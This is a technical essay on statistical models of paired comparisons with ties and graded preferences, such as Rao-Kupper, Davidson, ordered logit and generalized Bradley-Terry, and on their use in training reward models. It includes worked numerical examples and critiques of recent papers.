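The theorem describes each pair separately, and a reward model can't always match the fitted gaps for all pairs at once. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula gives fitted gaps of 0.77 between A and B, 0.77 between B and C, and 1.61 between A and C. In a reward model, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.54. The mismatch is small, but a model fitted to all three pairs would have to miss at least one of the gaps.

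Assuming that judges break ties by coin flip is a much bigger assumption. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie has still perceived a difference, but one below the threshold. If judges who must choose go with that faint impression, their choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly and there is no bias. Real annotators may do something else, such as breaking ties by length, as Nvidia instructed in its guidelines.

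Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested the theory in a simulation with known rewards. They trained one network with the tie model and another with Bradley-Terry, picking a random winner for each tied pair in the Bradley-Terry data. The tie model's reward gaps were closer to the true gaps by 0.021 on average at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These improvements are modest, given that the bound on the bias rises from 0.22 to 1.62 over the same range.

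They then tried to correct the bias in ordinary data without ties. Their method uses the formula above to find the true gap implied by the network's current gap, then subtracts the resulting bias before computing the Bradley-Terry loss. Taken literally, this subtraction makes the bias worse. The bias is negative when d is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap that enters the loss, and the network can fit the labels with an even smaller gap. At θ = 3, a true gap of 1 would be learned as 0.58, compared with 0.77 without the correction. Adding the bias, evaluated at the network's current gap, would recover the true value.

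The method still improved results on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of over 160,000 human choices between chatbot responses. The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model. For a very small model, accuracy on held-out choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, and even a perfect correction wouldn't change that. The gain therefore probably comes from a side effect on training, such as larger updates for close pairs. Excluding ties, a larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

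Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels for their last experiment, so they used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label ties in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties, about 0.5% of the data, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, about 2%. Neither figure fits well with θ = 5, at which even a gap of 3 would produce a tie 19% of the time. To give the ties more effect, the researchers trained on subsets with a rising share of tied pairs. The tie model's win rate over ordinary DPO rose with that share and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

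However, such a dataset heavily favours the tie model, which trains the language model to keep the reference policy's relative preference between tied responses. Ordinary DPO treats the same pairs as clear wins. The result suggests that treating ties as ties is better than treating them as wins, but developers who don't model ties usually drop them, and the experiment did not test that.

### Ties in recent systems

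Some developers now train on ties routinely. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, describe a reward model for generated video that uses Rao and Kupper's probabilities with θ = 5. Their annotators did not declare most of these ties. They rated each video from 1 to 3 on motion, visual quality and match to the prompt, and the team computed a weighted total, counting visual quality once and the other two twice. A difference of 1 or less made a tie, so a single step in visual quality was a tie and a single step in motion was a win. The tie loss was slightly more accurate than the plain Bradley-Terry loss on two public benchmarks:

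| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry loss | Tie loss |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench, ties included | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, ties excluded | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| GenAI-Bench, ties included | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| GenAI-Bench, ties excluded | 76.7% | 78.4% |

The table for this comparison swaps the "with ties" and "without ties" headings used in the main results. The headings in the main results are more plausible, since including ties makes the task harder. The largest gain, 3.5 points, is on a benchmark that includes ties, where a tie loss should help most. Limiting the reward gap on easy pairs, such as real videos against generated ones, had a much larger effect. Without that limit, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench fell from 72.2% to 62.2%.

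*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared dropping ties with labeling them 0.5 when training world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. A program supplied the preferences by checking which of two predictions was closer to the truth. The experiments covered two training methods in three small puzzle environments, with 10,000 labels and five runs each. Including ties reduced the average error in some cases and raised it in others, and most differences were within the margin of error. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered the error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. A tie here meant that two predictions had exactly equal errors, so these labels lacked the ambiguity of a human tie.

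A reward model can also predict ties without a tie parameter. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) trained a generative reward model, a language model that compares two responses in writing and ends with "A", "B" or "TIE". The team added 6,000 examples labelled as ties to the training data. On the company's own test set, the model recognized 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for an older model that gives each response a score. Overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 64.3%. The new model had different training data and reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "TIE" option. The high recognition rate could also come partly from predicting ties too often.

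Shopee uses these verdicts to train its chatbot. A response earns a reward of 1 if the reward model rates it better than or tied with a reference answer, and 0 if it rates it worse. Giving ties the full reward makes sense if the aim is to match a good reference answer, but a reward model that predicts too many ties will also reward responses slightly worse than the reference.

### Equal quality or an easy prompt?

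All these methods treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) challenges this for chatbot arenas, websites where users put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. Arenas rate models much as chess federations rate players, so a draw pulls two models' ratings together. The paper found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1% to 3% across four rating systems and three datasets, even though those votes included draws.

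Suppose two chatbots answer 100 prompts. Eighty are so easy that both answers are perfect and the judge calls a tie. On the other 20, chatbot X wins 15 and Y wins 5. Half-win coding gives X a lead of 0.20. Dropping the ties gives ln 3, about 1.10, and so does Davidson's model with ν estimated from the data. Rao and Kupper's model with an estimated threshold gives 0.60. If all the prompts had been hard and X had still won 3 to 1, every method would have given 1.10. The easy prompts lower X's lead under half-win coding and Rao and Kupper's model, but in Davidson's model they raise ν and leave the lead unchanged.

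Which answer is better depends on its use. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions should know that the two are usually equally good, which a lead of 1.10 doesn't show on its own. But that lead is needed to predict which chatbot will win on hard questions.

This problem affects reward models for single responses less, because they compare two answers to the same prompt. If the prompt is easy and both answers are perfect, the answers are equally good and the reward gap should be zero. In one of Liu, Ge and Zhu's examples, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, the other asks what kind of program they want, and ten reward models gave the two responses an average gap of only 0.003.

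Ties on hard prompts are more dangerous for a reward model. In the example of the two medicine doses, the untrained judge may call a tie because they can't tell which is right. Every method that keeps the tie will push the two rewards together, so the model learns that the dangerous dose is as good as the safe one. Dropping the tie at least avoids this. Developers could offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers and keep only the "equally good" ones as ties.

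## Ordered grades and learned thresholds

In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge compares the perceived difference between A and B with two limits, −α and α, and answers "A", "B" or "tie". Adding more limits allows more answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Statisticians call these limits cut points and this kind of model a threshold model or cumulative link model.

### From a score gap to a grade

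As in Rao and Kupper's model, the judge perceives the true gap d plus a standard logistic error and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Suppose the grades run from −3 to +3 and the cut points are −2, −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1 and 2. A perceived gap of 0.6 falls between 0.3 and 1, so the judge answers +1, "slightly better". On another day the same judge might perceive 2.7 and answer +3, "much better".

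If the interval for grade k runs from l to u, the probability of that grade is the chance that the perceived difference is below u minus the chance that it is below l:

P(r = k) = σ(u − d) − σ(l − d).

The lowest interval has no lower limit, so its second term is 0. The highest has no upper limit, so its first term is 1. This is the ordered logit model, and a normally distributed error gives the ordered probit model instead. With the cut points above, the ordered logit gives:

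| Grade | Interval | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −2 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| −2 | −2 to −1 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| −1 | −1 to −0.3 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.018 |
| 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.027 |
| +1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.056 |
| +2 | 1 to 2 | 0.150 | 0.231 | 0.150 |
| +3 | above 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

At d = 1 the most likely grade is +3, even though the true gap is only half the top cut point. The top interval has no upper end, so it includes every large positive error. A single "much better" is therefore weak evidence of a large gap.

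With two cut points, −α and α, the top grade has probability 1 − σ(α − d) = σ(d − α) and the bottom grade has probability σ(−α − d). These are the probabilities that A wins and that B wins in Rao and Kupper's model, and the middle grade corresponds to a tie. A single cut point at 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Merging two neighbouring grades removes the cut point between them and changes nothing else. If a developer keeps only the direction of each answer on a six-grade scale without a tie, like Nvidia's, the resulting binary labels follow Bradley-Terry with the same d. Grades and binary labels therefore estimate the same scores under this model, but grades carry more information about them.

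With ordered grades, the ten judges who all found A slightly better no longer produce an infinite fitted gap, as they did under Bradley-Terry. The likelihood peaks at d = 0.65, the middle of the interval for +1. The cut points must be estimated from other data, because ten identical answers alone would let the fit widen that interval without limit. The fitted gap is still infinite if all ten judges say "much better".

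### What fitted cut points look like

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted the model to an experiment from 1958. Thirty secretaries had compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, grading each preference as strong, moderate or mild, or reporting no preference. The fitted cut points were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The third brand scored highest and the fourth lowest, with a gap of 1.94 between them. For that pair the model reproduces the answers quite well:

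| Answer | Secretaries | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for brand 3 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Moderate preference for brand 3 | 13 | 11.0 |
| Mild preference for brand 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| No preference | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mild preference for brand 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Moderate preference for brand 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Strong preference for brand 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The cut points also show how wide an interval each grade covers, which can't be read from the grade's label. "Mild" covers an interval 0.46 wide and "moderate" one 1.57 wide, more than three times as much. Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 would have treated them as equally spaced.

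The ordered probit gave cut points of ±0.22, ±0.49 and ±1.38 and a gap of 1.10. These numbers are smaller than the logistic model's mainly because the two models use different units. The standard logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1 for the standard normal error. Dividing the logistic model's gap of 1.94 by 1.8 gives 1.08, close to the probit's 1.10. Both models fitted the 300 answers well, so the choice between them made little practical difference.

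Cut points can make little difference to the estimates when ties are rare. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a three-grade probit to analyse the choices of 303 Viennese students between six universities for a semester abroad. The fitted cut points of ±0.153 imply that two equally attractive universities would tie only 12% of the time. London's estimated lead over Stockholm, the least popular choice, was 0.998 with cut points and 0.982 when each tie counted as half a win.

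### Learning cut points with a reward model

Agresti estimated a few scores and cut points. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced the scores with a language model that gives each response a reward, and trained the model and the cut points together. Grades from −K to K require 2K cut points, c₋ₖ to cₖ without a c₀, because a tie covers the interval between c₋₁ and c₁.

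Their likelihood loss is −ln P(r = k), where k is the grade in the data and P is the ordered logit probability. Its effect on a reward gap has a simple form. One training step moves d in proportion to

P(grade lower than k) − P(grade higher than k),

with both probabilities taken from the current model. Suppose d is 3 and the annotator answered "slightly better". With the example cut points, the model gives lower grades a probability of 0.06 and higher grades 0.88, so the step reduces the gap. "Much better" would increase it. A Bradley-Terry label in favour of A would increase the gap in either case.

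The all-threshold loss, which Afsharrad and colleagues adapted from earlier work on ordinal prediction, breaks each grade into a set of yes-or-no facts. "Slightly better" means that the gap should be above −2, −1, −0.3 and 0.3 and below 1 and 2. The loss adds a logistic penalty for every cut point:

loss = sum over cut points c below the grade of −ln σ(d − c) + sum over cut points c above the grade of −ln σ(c − d).

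The all-threshold loss grows faster with the size of an error than the likelihood loss does. Suppose the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round, with d = −1. If the annotator said "slightly better", the likelihood loss is 2.35 and the all-threshold loss is 3.83. If the annotator said "much better", the likelihood loss is less than a third higher, at 3.05, while the all-threshold loss more than doubles to 8.83.

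Afsharrad and colleagues say that the all-threshold loss assumes no model of how people grade. It is still compatible with the ordered logit, because in that model the chance that a grade falls above a cut point c is exactly σ(d − c). Each term is then an ordinary logistic loss with the right probability, so with enough data both losses lead to the same scores. Their formula as printed has an indexing error that pushes the gap for "slightly better" into the interval for a tie and puts every other positive grade one interval too low. The version above uses the intervals from their likelihood loss.

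### Keeping the cut points in order

Gradient descent could move one cut point past another, which would give some grade a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by learning the distances between cut points instead of their positions, and writing each distance as an exponential, which is always positive. In the symmetric version,

c₁ = exp(a₁), c₂ = c₁ + exp(a₂), c₃ = c₂ + exp(a₃),

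and the negative cut points are the mirror images. The example's 0.3, 1 and 2 correspond to a₁ = −1.20, a₂ = −0.36 and a₃ = 0. Training can change these three numbers freely without ever breaking the order. The asymmetric version learns the lowest cut point directly and adds five such distances to reach the rest.

The thresholds must be symmetric about zero if the order in which a judge sees the options makes no difference. The chance of grade k or higher at gap d must then equal the chance of grade −k or lower at gap −d. The first is σ(d − cₖ) and the second is σ(c₋ₖ + d), so they are equal only if c₋ₖ = −cₖ. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as a theorem, and Agresti imposes the same condition for the same reason.

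Afsharrad and colleagues' argument for the asymmetric version is less convincing. They suggest that annotators may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. But an annotator who calls A much better than B also calls B much worse than A, and the sign of the grade depends only on which response came first. Asymmetric cut points can therefore capture a habit of favouring the first or second position, such as the slight lean towards the second response in HelpSteer2, but not a general reluctance to praise. Agresti proposes a single extra parameter for order effects, which shifts all the cut points together. The symmetric version of the likelihood loss did better than the asymmetric one in 10 of the 12 benchmark averages that Afsharrad and colleagues report.

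### Why the numbers run off to infinity

Even when a network fits its training data so well that every score gap lies inside the interval for its grade, it can reduce the loss further by multiplying all the rewards and cut points by the same number greater than 1.

If a pair has grade +2 and a gap of 1.5, halfway between the cut points 1 and 2, the probability of the observed grade is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 0.24. Doubling the gap and the cut points raises the probability to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 0.99. Because the error's spread stays fixed, enlarging these values has the same effect as making the judges more precise. No finite set of values is best, and Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for both of their losses.

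Afsharrad and colleagues saw the same growth in practice when they trained on HelpSteer3 without a penalty. The cut points kept spreading throughout training, and the rewards spread with them. Adding λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss stopped this. With λ = 1 the cut points settled early, while with λ = 0.1 the outer ones moved in sudden jumps between stable periods. Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints saved during those jumps because the rewards were unreliable.

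The paper states that the penalty guarantees a finite best solution, but the penalty applies only to the cut points. For a pair with the top grade, the likelihood loss is −ln σ(d − c₃), which keeps falling as the reward difference d grows, even if the cut point c₃ stays fixed. If a response only ever receives "much better" grades, nothing in the loss limits its reward. The rewards stayed bounded in the paper's penalized runs, but guaranteeing this would require a penalty on the rewards too.

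The penalty also pulls all the learned cut points towards zero, the outer ones hardest, so their sizes depend on λ as well as on the annotators. Afsharrad and colleagues criticize older methods, such as adding a fixed margin for each grade, because developers must choose the numbers by hand. Their method replaces several such numbers with one, λ, but they still had to choose it separately for different models and datasets.

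### How new is the framework?

Afsharrad and colleagues call their work the first principled framework for reward modelling with ordinal preferences. They are wrong to write that researchers had not applied ordinal regression to preference learning. Agresti's formula is the same ordered logit on the difference between two scores, and he credits earlier users of the model, including Tutz (1986). Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* derives a model for strength of preference from random utilities, with ties as a special case.

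Statisticians kept working on such models. Böckenholt and Dillon (1997), in *Modeling Within-Subject Dependencies in Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, developed logistic and normal versions for people who judge the same options in several pairs. Cattelan's review has a section on ordinal comparisons, and *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) includes a four-grade threshold model in a general theory of estimation from pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* does not cite Agresti, Tutz, or Rao and Kupper.

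It is more defensible to claim only that none of these statistical works trains a neural reward model, where joint training and runaway scores are practical problems. But Fageot and colleagues had already published a different probability model for graded comparisons in 2023, so even in machine learning, not all the older alternatives were improvised.

Older work also showed that treating one person's grades as independent can overstate the evidence for a difference, a problem the new framework doesn't address. Agresti asked 53 students to compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs, on five grades. The differences between the drinks were statistically significant when he treated each student's three answers as independent (p = 0.02), but not when he allowed those answers to be related (p = 0.18). He used a different model for grades in that test, but the same problem arises with cut points,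 because ten grades from one annotator can provide less information than ten grades from ten annotators.

### When annotators use the scale differently

Everything so far assumes that all annotators share one set of cut points, but some people say "much better" readily and others almost never do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. If the annotators judged comparable pairs, the one with the most ties had a threshold of at least 0.5 in Rao and Kupper's model, while the one with none had a threshold near zero.

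Suppose a shared model has the example's cut points of ±0.3, ±1 and ±2, but generous annotators' cut points are half as far from zero and strict annotators' are twice as far. Generous annotators then call A "much better" when they perceive a difference above 1, and strict annotators do so only when it exceeds 4. Given many judgements of a pair whose true gap is 1, the shared model would estimate a gap of about 1.6 from the generous annotators' grades and about 0.5 from the strict annotators' grades.

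If equal numbers of both groups judge every pair, these errors mostly cancel and the fitted gap is about 0.9. But the errors can reverse a ranking when different groups judge different pairs. Suppose strict annotators compare A with B, where A is truly ahead by 1, and generous annotators compare C with B, where C is truly ahead by 0.5. The shared model puts A ahead of B by 0.5 and C ahead of B by 0.8, so it ranks C above A even though A is truly ahead of C.

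Binary labels would avoid this mistake. If these annotators only had to pick the better item, the strict and the generous ones would choose A over B equally often, and Bradley-Terry would recover both gaps. Grades are more informative than binary labels if annotators use them the same way, but they let differences in grading habits affect the scores.

### Estimating separate cut points

The obvious remedy is to give each annotator their own cut points while keeping one set of scores for everyone. Cattelan describes several versions. Cut points can depend on known facts about a person or vary at random around a common average. An analyst can also sort people into a few groups whose members grade alike, or let cut points depend on the options being compared.

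*Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments* (Böckenholt, 2001) developed a multilevel model for comparisons with three possible answers, allowing for differences between judges. A multilevel model is useful when each person has given few answers, because it draws uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average. A symmetric seven-grade scale needs three cut points per person. HelpSteer3 has only about six pairs for every annotator, so even three judgements per pair would come to about 19 per person, spread over several grades. Cut points estimated separately for each person from so few answers would be very noisy.

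*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a simpler adjustment for a dataset of mental healthcare questions. It turns clinicians' numerical scores into binary comparisons and gives each clinician an offset and a slope in a Bradley-Terry model. It limits the offset to between −3 and 3 and the slope to between 0.5 and 2, so that the correction removes some noise without erasing most of the differences between clinicians. The model uses only the direction of each comparison, so a slope can't replace a full set of cut points.

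To estimate cut points for each annotator, a developer needs to know who gave each grade. HelpSteer2's overall grades are averaged across annotators, so they don't show how any one person used the scale. They also don't fit the ordered logit, which models a single judgement. A 0 among these averages means that annotators disagreed, but Afsharrad and colleagues interpret it to mean that the two responses are about equal or hard to separate.

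The pairs that annotators grade must also overlap. If one person grades only code and another only poems, generous grading is as hard to tell from large differences in quality as it was between the HelpSteer projects. In principle the model can separate the two by how often judgements of the same pair favour opposite items, because a large gap in quality produces few reversals whatever the cut points. But this works only if the noise has the same spread for code and for poems. Having both people grade some of the same pairs is a much safer check.

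Repeated judgements by one person help separate that person's noise from their grading habits. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, on a five-grade scale and without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, two independent judgements would agree that often if each picked the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. "Slightly better" grades were less consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

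Those 75 repeats are too few to fit ten sets of cut points. A larger study could have every annotator grade the same pairs, ranging from near-ties to obvious differences, to show who grades strictly. Having them regrade some of those pairs later would also show who grades erratically.

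## Numerical outcomes and the generalized Bradley-Terry family

Cut points become awkward when judges answer with numbers. A threshold model would need 20 cut points for Tournesol's slider, and a football result has no highest grade. In the approach of Fageot and colleagues, an analyst instead specifies the distribution of answers when two options are equally good, and one formula then gives the distribution for every other gap in quality.

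### From equal options to unequal ones

The distribution of outcomes between two equally good options is the root law, f. Suppose that judges comparing two equally good responses call a tie 40% of the time. They say "slightly better" (r = ½) 20% of the time in each direction and "much better" (r = 1) 10% of the time in each direction. To find how they answer when A leads by d, multiply each of these probabilities by exp(r d), then divide by the total so that they add up to 1. For d = 1:

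| Outcome r | Root law f(r) | exp(r) | Product | Probability at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| −½ | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.121 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| ½ | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.330 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.234 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.160 | 1.000 |

In general,

P(r at gap d) = f(r) exp(r d) / Z(d), where Z(d) = sum over all outcomes of f(r) exp(r d).

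For outcomes on a continuous scale, f is a density and an integral replaces the sum. Each root law gives a different model, and these models form the generalized Bradley-Terry (GBT) family. A later paper, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), states the formula with the sign convention used here.

If the order of the options makes no difference, the root law must be symmetric about zero. Its tails must also be thin enough that Z(d) is finite for every gap d. Tails that shrink like exp(−|r|) are too heavy, because exp(r d) grows at least as fast once d reaches 1.

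The exponential weight is an assumption about judges and does not follow from the root law f. One argument for it is that it changes f as little as possible. Of all distributions with a given average outcome, the weighted one is closest to f in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The other argument is that it makes the loss very simple.

### The loss and the expected outcome

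The cumulant function is the logarithm of the normalizing total, Φ(d) = ln Z(d). Taking minus the logarithm of the probability above gives

−ln P(r at gap d) = Φ(d) − r d − ln f(r).

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so training can ignore it. The loss for one comparison is

loss = Φ(d) − r d.

The derivatives of Φ have a direct meaning. Differentiating Z(d) brings down a factor of r in each term, so

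Φ′(d) = Z′(d) / Z(d) = [sum of r f(r) exp(r d)] / Z(d),

which is the average outcome at gap d. Differentiating again gives

Φ″(d) = Z″(d) / Z(d) − [Z′(d) / Z(d)]²,

the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which is the variance. In the example, judges at a gap of 1 give an average outcome of 0.29 with a variance of 0.28.

The slope of the loss with respect to d is Φ′(d) − r, so a training step moves the gap in proportion to r − Φ′(d), the observed outcome minus the expected one. If the current gap is 1 and the judge answers "slightly better", the outcome of 0.5 exceeds the expected 0.29 and the gap grows, while a tie would shrink it. With only two options, the fitted gap makes Φ′(d) equal the average outcome.

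A variance is positive unless every answer is the same, so Φ curves upwards everywhere. The loss is therefore convex in the scores, and an optimizer cannot get stuck in a false minimum. This holds when fitting the scores directly, but not when fitting the weights of a neural network that produces them. GBT models have no advantage over threshold models in this respect. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, proved the equivalent property for exponential-family outcomes, which include the GBT models, and noted that ordered-logit models have it too. Their framework already covered binary, graded and continuous outcomes, so the GBT paper's main additions are its guarantees about how the fitted scores respond to judgements.

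### The main cases

The table gives the two functions for five root laws. It uses the hyperbolic functions sinh d = (exp(d) − exp(−d))/2 and cosh d = (exp(d) + exp(−d))/2, with tanh d = sinh d / cosh d and coth d = 1 / tanh d.

| Root law | Φ(d) | Expected outcome Φ′(d) | At d = 1 | At d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: −1 or 1, equally likely | ln cosh d | tanh d | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| Davidson: −½, 0 or ½ | ln[(cosh(d/2) + ν) / (1 + ν)] | sinh(d/2) / [2(cosh(d/2) + ν)] | 0.12 (ν = 1) | 0.32 (ν = 1) |
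| K equally likely levels, evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | ln[sinh(Kd/(K−1)) / (K sinh(d/(K−1)))] | [K coth(Kd/(K−1)) − coth(d/(K−1))] / (K−1) | 0.45 (K = 5) | 0.86 (K = 5) |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | ln(sinh d / d) | coth d − 1/d | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian with variance v | v d² / 2 | v d | v | 3v |

With binary outcomes −1 and 1, the probability that A wins is exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(−d)), which is σ(2d). In Bradley-Terry it is σ(d), so the binary GBT model is Bradley-Terry with every score halved. Fageot and colleagues drop this factor of 2 in the last step of their derivation and present the two models as identical. The ranking is unaffected, but a developer who copies a prior or a penalty from one model to the other will apply it at the wrong strength. Coding the outcomes as −½ and ½ removes the discrepancy.

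The same coding, with ties coded as 0, gives Davidson's model. If equal options tie with probability ν/(1 + ν) and each wins with half the remaining probability, then weighting these probabilities by exp(r d) makes the win, tie and loss probabilities proportional to exp(d/2), 2ν and exp(−d/2), as in Davidson's formula.

Fageot and colleagues assume that equally good options are equally likely to receive any of K evenly spaced answers. K = 2 gives the binary case, and the distribution approaches the uniform law as K grows. With the 21 positions on Tournesol's slider, the predicted outcome for a gap of 1 is 0.34, compared with 0.31 for a continuous slider.

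Under the uniform law, the unanimous panel from the first section can have a finite fitted gap. If ten judges all put the slider at 0.5, the fitted gap d solves coth d − 1/d = 0.5, which gives d ≈ 1.8. The gap is infinite only if all ten push the slider to the end.

The uniform law is also closely related to Bradley-Terry. Adding up the density over positive outcomes gives

P(r > 0) = (exp(d) − 1) / (exp(d) − exp(−d)) = σ(d).

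Keeping only the direction of each slider answer would therefore give ordinary Bradley-Terry data with the same scores, so we can calculate how much information the position adds. In a GBT model, the variance Φ″(d) is also the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the gap can be estimated from one judgement. For two equal options, it is 1/3 with the slider position and 1/4 with the direction alone, so three slider answers are about as informative as four binary ones. At a gap of 3, a slider answer is 2.2 times as informative as a binary one, because nearly every binary label then favours the same option. These figures assume that people use the slider as the model describes.

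**Gaussian.** With a normal root law, completing the square gives

v d² / 2 − r d = (r − v d)² / (2v) − r² / (2v).

The last term doesn't involve d, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the squared difference between the outcome and v d, which is ordinary least squares. Outcomes at gap d follow a normal distribution with mean v d and variance v. The GBT paper gives the mean as the root law's standard deviation times d, but it should be the variance times d, and the two agree only when v = 1. The direction of a Gaussian outcome follows Thurstone's model, since P(r > 0) is the standard normal cumulative distribution function at √v d.

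Least squares suits unbounded outcomes better than grades. Suppose "much better" is the highest answer, coded as 1, and v = 1/3. The expected outcome reaches 1 at a gap of 3, and at any larger gap it exceeds every answer the judge can give. Minimizing the loss then brings the gap back towards 3, even when every judge has chosen the highest grade. Under the uniform law, the expected outcome approaches 1 but never reaches it, so fitting the same answers keeps increasing the gap.

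The variance of the root law explains most of the differences between the table's numerical columns. Near d = 0, the expected outcome is roughly this variance times d. The variance is 1 for binary outcomes, 1/2 for five equal levels and 1/3 for the uniform law, so a gap of 1 gives a different expected outcome in each model.

### Neighbouring grades and cut points

Statisticians already had a GBT model for grades under another name, the adjacent-category model. Its defining property concerns the odds between two answers:

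ln[P(r₂) / P(r₁)] = ln[f(r₂) / f(r₁)] + (r₂ − r₁) d.

In the adjacent-category model with evenly spaced grades, increasing the gap by 1 multiplies the odds of each grade against the grade just below it by the same factor. In the ordered logit, the factor exp(d) applies instead to the odds of landing above a cut point rather than below it. The models coincide when there are two possible answers, but with three, as Han and colleagues note, the adjacent-category model is Davidson's, not Rao and Kupper's.

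The two models can be hard to tell apart when gaps are small. The next table uses the ordered logit from the previous section, with cut points at ±0.3, ±1 and ±2, and takes its distribution of grades for equal options as a root law. When the seven grades are coded from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.3, both models give nearly the same average grade near d = 0.

| Grade | Ordered logit, d = 1 | GBT, d = 1 | Ordered logit, d = 3 | GBT, d = 3 |
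|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| +1 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| +2 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0.274 |
| +3 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.731 | 0.536 |

At a gap of 1, the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.02. At a gap of 3, the ordered logit assigns more probability to "much better" answers in both directions, while the GBT model assigns more to moderate answers.

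The GBT model and the ordered logit differ more when judges disagree. In a GBT model, the data affect the scores only through the products r d, so with the comparisons fixed, the scores depend only on each option's total outcome. Ten judges who all answer +1 give the same fitted gap as five who answer +3 and five who answer −1, because both panels average +1. That gap is 0.96 in the GBT model above. The ordered logit gives 0.65 for the unanimous panel, as before, and 1.14 for the divided one, because the ordered logit's top interval has no upper end.

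Totals make GBT models easy to explain and update. *G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2020) uses the adjacent-category model for sports ratings for this reason. In Elo's system, a player's rating changes after each game in proportion to the actual score minus the expected score. The same rule works for any number of grades under the adjacent-category model, with r as the score and Φ′(d) as the expected score, but models based on cut points don't lead to such a simple rule.

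Ordered logit models have two advantages over GBT models with fixed grade values. First, merging neighbouring grades in an ordered logit gives another ordered logit, but merging them in a GBT model usually gives a model outside the GBT family, because the merged grade no longer has a single value of r. Second, an ordered logit requires only the order of the grades, while a GBT analyst must give each grade a number. Szczecinski avoids the second problem by estimating those numbers from the data, fixing only the top and bottom grades at 1 and −1.

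### Goal differences

Goals in football have no natural upper limit. A common model treats each team's goals as a Poisson count, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. If the two teams' counts are independent, the goal difference has a Skellam distribution. Joseph Irwin derived the case of equal rates in 1937, and John Skellam derived the general case in 1946 (*Modelling handball outcomes using univariate and bivariate approaches*, 2024).

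Irwin's distribution is the root law, and weighting it by exp(r d) produces Skellam's. The formula in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (2024) shows why. If the teams score at rates λ₁ and λ₂, the probability of a goal difference k contains the factor (λ₁/λ₂)^(k/2), and the rest depends on k only through the product λ₁λ₂. Setting λ₁ = μ exp(d) and λ₂ = μ exp(−d) turns that factor into exp(k d) and keeps the product at μ². The model's functions are

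Φ(d) = 2μ(cosh d − 1) and Φ′(d) = 2μ sinh d.

With μ = 1.3, two equal teams draw 26% of their matches. At a gap of 0.3, the stronger team scores 1.75 goals on average and the weaker one 0.96, an expected difference of 0.79.

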